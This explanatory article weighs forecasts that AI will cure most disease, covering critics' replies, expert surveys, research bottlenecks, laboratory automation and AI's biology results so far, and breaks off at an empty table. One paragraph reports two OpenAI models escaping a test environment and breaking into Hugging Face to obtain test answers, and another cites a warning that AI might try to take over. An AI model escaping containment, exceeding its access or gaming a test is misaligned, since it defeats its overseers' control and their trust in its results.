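# Could superintelligence cure most disease and end most death, and what would governance have to get right?

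## The claim, who makes it and what people die of

Several heads of artificial intelligence companies predict that AI will cure most human disease within about a decade. A few also expect it to greatly lengthen human life or make most death avoidable. Much of this depends on government, because regulators decide what proof a new drug needs before doctors may prescribe it, and lawmakers are still deciding how much freedom to give the companies that build AI.

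The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026 he wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in roughly five to ten years. He gave the same range in September, after Claude had found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public with a video for investors, in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Constantin's *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (2026).

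Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, had made a similar forecast in 2025, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. His forecast was broader than Amodei's but more hedged.

### Powerful AI, superintelligence and alignment

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of fast copies. His medical forecast depends only on AI of this kind, not on superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field.

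In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected the great medical advances within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In the investors' video he counted from November 2026 instead. The two statements agree only if powerful AI arrives by about 2031, and an arrival that late would require medicine to move at the fastest pace in the essay.

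Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Misuse is a different problem, in which people deliberately use a working system to cause harm. A failure of alignment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of two of its models inside a computer environment that its staff believed they had sealed. The models found a way out to the internet and, though nobody had asked them to, spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

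### The replies

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and Germany's former health minister, replied to Amodei that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible, Constantin reported. On 11 November, Business Insider published objections from doctors and a biotech executive. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), some medical critics expected AI to play an important part against cancer and Alzheimer's but saw no chance of a complete cure in ten years because trials take so long.

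Drug developers and researchers replied on X, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, collected their posts in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol called the goal impossible, though he described himself as very optimistic about AI in health. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug maker Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" because most of biology is still unmapped and proving that a drug works in randomised trials takes longest. He expects steady, incremental progress. Another critic, Rich Law, said that existing data cover less than 1% of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years in clinical trials.

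By Law's figures, a drug that enters human trials by late 2028 would reach patients by Amodei's deadline even if its trials were slow, and one with quick trials could start them as late as 2031. Trial times alone therefore do not rule out important new cancer drugs by 2036. They do count against a cure for every major cancer, because researchers would need to find nearly all the necessary drugs within two to five years, and Law thinks they lack the data to do so. Most of these critics assumed that trials would take as long as they do today, but Amodei expects them to shorten when drugs work better.

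Nicolas Kirchuk, chief executive of a precision oncology company, called a different goal realistic: turning advanced cancer into a chronic condition that people live with, as many now do with HIV. That would be an enormous gain, though it would not be a cure.

### Four separate claims

Kirchuk's answer points to a wider confusion, because people on both sides run together four claims that need different evidence.

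The least disputed claim is that AI will speed up research. Ricks and Topol accept it to some extent. Amodei holds an extreme version of it, that AI could bring a hundred years of medical progress in ten, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

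Amodei and Hassabis both predict cures for most diseases. Anthropic's seven co-founders were more cautious in their letter to investors, writing that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially" curing cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infections.

Much longer lives would take more than curing individual diseases, since a person cured of cancer at eighty still has an eighty-year-old heart and brain. Amodei speculated in 2024 that human life expectancy could double. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expects people who survive to 2030 to reach longevity escape velocity, the hypothetical point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Elon Musk notes that nobody has an old left arm and a young right one, and infers that ageing follows a programme people could rewrite. The body does age together, but it would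 also do so if its parts wore out at the same rate.

Brockman was the only one of these speakers to talk explicitly about an end to most death, which he described as "death becoming a choice". Amodei has said only that he hopes people might, with luck, live as long as they want. Even if a treatment stopped ageing altogether, people would still die from accidents, violence and new infections.

Most of these speakers have a financial interest in the claim. Anthropic's share offering was worth $81.34 billion, and the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026). Fortune reported that its prospectus disclosed $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion, so buyers were paying largely for what AI might do in the future. The biotech executive Rami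 Elghandour complained that the medical promise reeked "of desperation".

Amodei had called such promises a liability three months earlier. In an August post, which the programmer Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog, he wrote that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that the remedy was "actually curing cancer". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also committed to avoiding empty promises until there were real accomplishments. The November video is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

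A commercial motive does not make the forecast false or insincere. Amodei published the argument in 2024, two years before the public could buy the shares. He told the Nasdaq audience about his father, who died of a disease whose cure rate rose to roughly 95% three or four years later. Ricks runs a company that sells medicines, and it also has a stake in what investors believe about the industry.

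### What forecasters expect

People with less at stake have also given numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked what would happen to health if AI progress up to 2030 turned out slow or rapid. For the United States, it asked about period life expectancy, the average life of a newborn if that year's death rates never changed, which is now 79. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 85 in 2100 after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

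Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many of the experts doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of any near-term fall in deaths, and blamed the current deaths on weak health systems and poverty.

In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the institute described the rapid scenario as a world in which, by 2030, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The median expert still foresaw a gain of 16 years by the end of the century, far short of a doubling. The average expert in 2025 gave that scenario 23%, though the figure may not be a probability. A commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question literally asked what share of panellists would pick each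 scenario in December 2030.

The panel also expects very capable AI to arrive much later than the company heads do. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, put the date at 2050.

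These dates may be too late. In the same survey, the experts estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the research organisation METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. This affects the life-expectancy forecasts less, because they assume rapid progress and reflect doubt about medicine and its reach.

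### What people die of

The United Nations projects 63.6 million deaths in 2026, or 174,349 a day, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026). The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source on causes, counted 60.0 million in 2023, its newest year, or about 164,000 a day. The usual round figure of 170,000 a day lies between the two. The shares below come from Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. The daily numbers are calculated from those shares, and injuries are what remains after subtracting the other groups.

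| Cause, 2023 | Share of deaths | Deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Non-communicable disease | 75% | 123,000 |
| of which heart and circulatory disease | 32% | 53,000 |
| of which cancers | 18% | 30,000 |
| Infectious disease | 14% | 23,000 |
| Maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 3.6% | 6,000 |
| Injuries | about 7% | 12,000 |

Statisticians do not count age-related disease as a separate category. The nearest measure is non-communicable disease, which includes some illnesses that affect young people and excludes pneumonia and other infections, which kill many very old people. Cancer and heart disease, two of the four conditions Amodei named, account for half of all deaths if stroke is counted as heart disease.

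A large part of that half does not depend on new discoveries. According to *The European Program for Prevention (EPP)*, cardiovascular deaths rose from 13.1 million in 1990 to 19.2 million in 2023, and modifiable risks account for nearly 80% of the health lost to these diseases. Those risks include high blood pressure, which doctors already know how to lower, as well as diet, cholesterol and air pollution.

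The age at which people die also varies widely between regions. Five million children under five die each year, many of them from preventable causes. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues found in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) that the mean age at death in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023 was 38.0 years for women and 35.6 for men. A drug against ageing would do little to prevent these early deaths. But it would matter more each decade as the world's population ages. The UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100.

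### From discovery to survival

For AI to save a woman of sixty who would otherwise die of cancer at eighty, researchers using it must first discover a treatment, and trials must then prove in people that it works and is safe. If the treatment doesn't affect ageing, another disease of old age will probably kill her within years, so a much longer life needs an effect on ageing too. Her health system must also deliver the treatment at a price that she or her government can pay. The slowest of these steps, the bottleneck, limits the whole process however fast AI makes the others.

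In August, Amodei argued that real cures would win back public trust. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce advances and remain among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on pricing, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

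All of this assumes that the AI stays safe and under human control while it does the work. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, doubts that it will. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that on 10 November, the day Anthropic's video appeared, Christiano told a Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He suggested that AI might try to take over within three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how much risk of that kind a person might accept for a longer life. Christiano's timing is the more immediate problem for the medical forecast, because three years is less than Law's shortest estimate for taking a single drug through clinical trials.

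## How much faster research could go if thinking were cheap

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argued that powerful AI could make biological discovery about ten times faster, and his medical forecasts depend on that estimate.

Many biologists doubt such claims because they think AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve what exists. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or by instructing human staff, and invent new ways of measuring. Each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

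How much they would achieve depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when more thinking goes into it and nothing else changes. The returns can be low when something else limits the work. For example, a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little by hiring theorists.

### Why more talent might bring more discoveries

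Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing; CRISPR, which lets scientists edit chosen genes; mRNA vaccines, which can be quickly adapted to a new virus; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

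Dario Amodei thinks a shortage of talent holds back major discoveries in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have, and many grew out of small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money does not explain the delay. Most also don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at the same time. He therefore guesses that hundreds remain to be made and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times faster. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

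His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because for most of that time nobody knew what the system did. Researchers showed only in 2007 that it defends bacteria against viruses, and by 2012 they had turned it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Better thinkers might also have discovered its function sooner, but they would still have needed the experiments.

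Scientists who make repeated discoveries are better evidence, although one famous result also attracts more money and better students. The mRNA vaccines were delayed partly because other scientists would not support the work. More talent helps prevent such delays only if funders and employers recognise it.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei names five things that hold research back however clever the researchers are. One is the speed of the physical world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also so complex that far more computing power improves predictions only slightly. The last two limits are human constraints, meaning laws, habits and governments,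 and the laws of physics, which nobody can get around.

In biology he expects the first three to matter most, and human constraints to come in later, during clinical trials. He also thinks AI could loosen several of the limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments.

These limits are why Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. To fit a century of progress into a single year, scientists would have to get many things right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. Every experiment takes a minimum time, and researchers need a minimum number of rounds to learn what they cannot work out by logic. But many lines of research could run side by side, so he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, though very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

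### The bottleneck formula

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how demanding a tenfold gain is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to (1 − f) + f/s of what it was. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), and faster thinking cannot raise that limit. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives an example in which engineers spend 20% of their time writing designs. An AI that writes them 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast one would make it 1.25 times faster.

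Thinking takes up a much larger share of the time in biology. If it takes 70% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the work AI cannot speed up takes at most 10% of the original time. The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Whole project, if AI does that share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
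|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical three-year project in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They assumed 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biological processes that nothing could shorten. Making the thinking 100 times faster cut the project from 36 months to 12.2, a threefold gain. Also making the laboratory work 25 times faster cut it to 3.6 months, the tenfold gain Amodei predicts.

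Three of those 3.6 months are biological waiting, so the result depends heavily on the assumed waiting time. If the wait were six months, the same improvements would make the project only 5.6 times faster.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. These lasted 72 months on average, and thinking took 73% of the time, so the projects could have gone at most 3.7 times faster if thinking had taken no time. Nearly all the researchers thought the assumed speed-ups were too high for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress at least moderately. The sample is small, and the researchers answered in 2025, when AI was much weaker.

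The 73% also includes a lot of time not spent thinking, such as waiting for ethics approval and journal review, because the study counted everything except running experiments. Ethics approvals take 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, even though reviewers spend only about six hours on a review. An AI that could write perfect applications and papers in a second would still have to wait for approval and review, unless ethics committees and journals changed how they work.

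### More projects and fewer failures

Amdahl's law describes one project with a fixed list of steps, whereas Amodei's tenfold figure is about how much the whole field discovers. A field can also go faster by using extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts this point, known as Gustafson's law, with Amdahl's law.

If each project ran three times faster and a little over three times as many ran at once, biology would finish ten times as many projects a year. It would also need ten times as much laboratory work. Researchers who now spend two-thirds of their time thinking could triple their laboratory hours if AI did the thinking. The rest of the increase would have to come from robots, new staff and new buildings.

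Adding laboratories to run more projects at once doesn't help when each project needs the result of the one before. Five three-year projects in a row take 15 years. If each took 12.2 months, they would take about five years.

Avoiding failures does shorten the biological waiting, because each avoided failure removes a whole step. Suppose the three months of waiting in the imaginary project are three one-month cell cultures, and the first two fail. If AI chose the right experiment at the start, only one month of waiting would remain, and the maximum speedup would rise from 12 times to 36 times.

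Scientists can get a similar effect by making many attempts at once. If each has a 10% chance of success, making them one at a time takes ten rounds on average, while making 22 at once gives a 90% chance of at least one success in the first round. Running so many attempts takes a lot of material, and they have to fail for unrelated reasons. Twenty-two Alzheimer's drugs based on the same mistaken theory would probably all fail. And a study of how patients are doing three months after treatment takes at least three months, however well its designers chose it.

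### Slow experiments and automated laboratories

Soon after the essay appeared, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, argued in a reply, *Levers for Biological Progress*, that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Making a single human gene costs several hundred dollars. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020.

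Experiments are also hard to repeat. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to work out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish.

Poor measurement makes this worse. Most methods capture a few kinds of molecule at a single moment, so scientists rarely see how a cell changes. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have no known function. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. More thinking about existing data is unlikely to explain results like that if no instrument has recorded the cause.

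McCarty thinks scientists could remove these bottlenecks without AI, and faster with it. They could replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. The nonprofit E11 Bio hopes to map all the connections in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, a job that the Wellcome Trust priced at $10 billion. McCarty and Amodei disagree mostly about order. McCarty wants faster experiments and better instruments first, so that AI has something to learn from, while Amodei expects AI to invent the instruments.

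Automated laboratories are the most direct attempt to speed up the physical work. In the laboratories that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes, an algorithm picks the next experiment, software turns that choice into machine instructions, and robots run the experiment. The algorithm then learns from the result and chooses again.

The reported speedups vary widely. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person who needs half a day for each. Much of that gain came from handling 16 samples in parallel. Another robot took 72 hours to make a set of 20 compounds that takes 120 hours by hand. An AI-guided protein engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. Its researchers thought it could take one to two weeks if the system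 ran continuously.

Some of the remaining work is setting up the machines, which AI already does well. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an AI agent that writes instructions for laboratory equipment. It got 97% of them right first time in three simulated laboratories covering chemistry, biology and materials science, but simulated laboratories don't have physical faults such as leaking gaskets. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that automated laboratories can complete cycles of experiments within narrow setups but are not yet general scientists that can work unattended. It also cites evidence that AI models that answer scientific questions well are not reliably competent in the laboratory.

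### The missing data and the virtual cell

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that medicine has nothing comparable to the billions of examples of human writing, already on the internet, that language models learned from. Scientific papers only describe bodies, and an AI would need detailed measurements of the bodies themselves, from people of many ages, ancestries and illnesses. Privacy laws make those measurements hard to collect. Feedback is also slower, since a treatment's side effects may take years to appear, while people can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds.

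Commenters replied that a superintelligence could create its own data by running trillions of tiny experiments on tissue, or by studying zebrafish that develop cancer within two to four weeks. The post's author answered that this depended on one assumption after another. Fish and tissue would give faster feedback, but a treatment that works in them may still fail in people.

Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, is already pursuing a more modest version of the reply. It calls data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a change, and plans to run more than one billion cell experiments to supply that data. A good virtual cell would let scientists replace some slow experiments with calculations. In the bottleneck formula, that work would move from the fixed part to the part that AI speeds up, which would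 raise the limit on how much faster research could go.

Arc also runs an annual contest for such models. In 2026, teams had to predict how six kinds of human cell respond when scientists turn down particular genes, 300 in each kind (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Arc gave them only measurements of the undisturbed cells. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment.

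DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of the Arc virtual cell competition, gives the winner's score as 0.44 and the runner-up's as 0.33. All of the top five teams started from the results of real experiments on other cells and adjusted them. Even a company that had trained a large model on 37 million cells combined the model's predictions with measured results.

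The models were good at carrying over what cells have in common but poor at predicting how they differ. In the validation round, the ten best models predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between the responses of different kinds of cell, while the true figure was 0.55. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that the models do not yet add much to a direct measurement from another kind of cell. *VCBench* (2026), a separate test of virtual cells, reports that simple averages can match or beat elaborate models in some settings, although measures that focus on the specific effect of each change can favour the elaborate models.

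These results support the data objection for now, but they also suggest that people can reduce the shortage. The winner, the sequencing company Illumina, credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 disease-related cell lines (Illumina, 2026). The runners-up were two independent researchers with no laboratory. DeepTech reports that they combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies and put great effort into making them comparable. AI could take over this kind of patient work.

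### Choosing experiments, and finding new ideas

AI might also need less data if it chose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research, not biology, using eight problems that covered tasks such as training language models and choosing the data for them. The AI under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the AI was compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

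The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

If the skill carried over to biology, it could speed up the imaginary three-year project further. Suppose thinking became 100 times faster and better choices cut all twelve months of laboratory work and waiting by a factor of 2.3. The project would then go 6.6 times faster, compared with about three times faster from the change in thinking speed alone.

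This result may not carry over fully to biology. Scoring a result in Jaffe and Sherburn's test usually took under ten minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for one. When they hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, although four problems are too few for a firm conclusion. They also classified 540 of the AI solutions by originality and found none with a truly new component, but the human experts' solutions had none either, so the problems may not have required one. The better models mostly recombined known methods, and Amodei expects many discoveries to come from connecting things that scientists already know.

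In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work on the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge for 34 days, with a researcher steering them through short messages. The team had little experience with virtual cell models, yet it came 102nd of 807 in the final round for about $7,700. The agents ran 4,550 experiments by themselves, but the largest single gain came after the researcher pointed out that one of the contest's six measures had been zero in every entry.

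Wang and colleagues' progress became more expensive as they went on. The first 56% of the improvement cost about $170 per hundredth of a point, and the rest about $1,080 per hundredth. They estimate that doubling the budget would have raised their score only from 0.23 to about 0.27.

Their experience is a small example of a broader objection, that new ideas get harder to find as scientists use up the easy ones. If so, ten times the research effort would bring less than ten times the progress. The best-known evidence in medicine is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the trend for drug development to become exponentially slower and more expensive. This trend is a problem for Amodei's argument because research tools were improving at the same time. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, by McCarty's figures, but drugs did not become cheaper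 to develop.

AI could still outpace this trend for some time because it makes research effort so cheap. A sixfold rise in cost matters little when it starts from $170, but far more when each attempt needs animals or a new machine. Most of the large gains in Wang and colleagues' campaign came from better ways of measuring progress and running the search, which fits Amodei's view that tools drive discovery. He blames much of the slowness of drug development on trials, which have to be large because most new drugs barely work. If he is right, finding ten times as many drugs of today's quality would mainly lengthen the queue for trials, so AI would also have to find much better drugs.

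## What AI has done in biology so far, and whether it takes a general system

Researchers have used AI to predict the shapes of almost all known proteins, to find new enzymes and antibiotics, and to design several drugs that are now in large trials. But by December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI designed. Nearly all the results in animals and patients came from specialised tools. General AI models, the kind Amodei's forecast depends on, started making biological discoveries only recently.

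### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, is the best-known achievement of AI in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists used to spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, with a typical error smaller than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules.

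Two conditions made AlphaFold possible. Laboratories had spent fifty years collecting measured protein shapes in one public database, which gave it about 170,000 examples to learn from, and researchers could check its predictions against measurements. Few medical questions meet both conditions, because patient data are scarce and results come slowly.

Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist find a place where a drug could attach, but it doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient. DeepMind's parent company set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, and its progress shows how much work remains. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not announced a drug in human trials by the end of July. Hassabis, who runs the company, had expected its first trials by the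 end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

### Discoveries with specialised tools

Other scientists have used AlphaFold to make discoveries. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching for sequences similar to known ones, which fails when the sequences of related enzymes have diverged too far. Their shapes often stay similar for longer. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, and her colleagues combined AlphaFold's predictions with older software to find previously unknown members of the Cas13 family of CRISPR enzymes, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that her team later used an AI design platform to make an enzyme that does not exist in nature and can bind and cut DNA.

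Some results have also held up in animals. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules whose effects on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, then used it to search a library of existing drugs and drug candidates. The model identified a molecule previously studied as a diabetes drug. The researchers named it halicin and found that it cured mice of infections that resist most antibiotics.

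The clearest benefit to patients so far came from a new use for an old drug. Early in 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its AI system to search the medical literature for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In the British RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned about 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. The FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022. Chemists had made baricitinib years earlier, so it doesn't count as a drug designed with AI, but the AI search helped to save lives. The drug reached patients quickly because doctors already knew it was reasonably safe.

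### General AI agents in the laboratory

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using other software as it goes. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of its Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it suggested the answer that his team had reached after about ten years of work and had not yet published. A paper his group published in 2023 had already described part of the mechanism, which made the test easier. In another test, the system proposed existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and some of them killed leukaemia cells in a dish.

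Rodriques's organisation, FutureHouse, reported a similar result in May 2025. Its agents proposed that ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, might treat a common cause of blindness in old age, and they analysed the experiments, which people carried out on eye cells. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, followed with Kosmos, an agent that can work for up to 12 hours and read about 1,500 papers in a single run. Independent scientists judged about four-fifths of the statements in its reports accurate, but a much smaller share of those that interpreted the results. According to Anthropic, Stanford University's Biomni gives an agent access to hundreds of biological databases and programs, so that researchers spend less time learning to use each one.

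In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered a new enzyme system largely by themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the aim was to test whether general models can speed up the kind of discovery that gave biologists CRISPR. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins and asked it to find new systems built around enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and the agents sent 19 reports to the scientists.

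One of those reports began when an agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme in the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR has similar repeats, which bacteria copy into short RNA molecules that guide its cutting enzyme to a target. Anthropic's scientists showed in lab experiments that the new repeats also produce short RNAs, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme works or that it uses those RNAs. The hope that this is a new gene editor rests on its resemblance to the few known systems with the same features, which can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

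Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, wrote that the system's usefulness, if any, remains unclear. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement was controversial by October. CRISPR's history suggests there is a long way to go, since regulators first approved a medicine based on it in 2023, more than thirty years after scientists first noticed its repeats.

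A less famous result may matter more to drug makers. Many medicines work by attaching tightly to a protein in the body, and designing a new protein that does this usually takes a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design small proteins that would attach to 15 targets, and left them to work for one or two days at a time. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs attached, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 23% and 35%, depending on the setup, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

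Claude decided where on each target a new protein should attach, ran public design programs that specialists already use, and chose the best candidates from their output. The programs did the molecular calculations needed to work out the proteins' shapes, and Claude, a general model, replaced the expert who normally runs them. This approach failed on one especially smooth bacterial protein, to which none of its 90 designs attached. Anthropic describes a protein that attaches well as only the first step towards a drug.

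Anthropic also tested the model on routine chemistry. A contract laboratory had measured a compound to check its identity and purity, and Claude Opus 5 analysed the raw files in less than 25 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had taken four days, although its staff spent only about two minutes processing each of the main measurements. This suggests that much of the time AI saves on work like this is time the sample would otherwise spend waiting for a person.

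### The drugs furthest along in human trials

The FDA does not record whether AI helped discover a drug, so the label "AI-designed" depends on who applies it. Some companies use AI to choose the target (the protein in the body that the drug acts on), some use it to design the molecule, and some only use it to improve a molecule they already have. The three leading drugs include one molecule that AI designed and one that it only improved. Rentosertib is the only one of the three whose target and molecule both came from AI.

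| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Stage in late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
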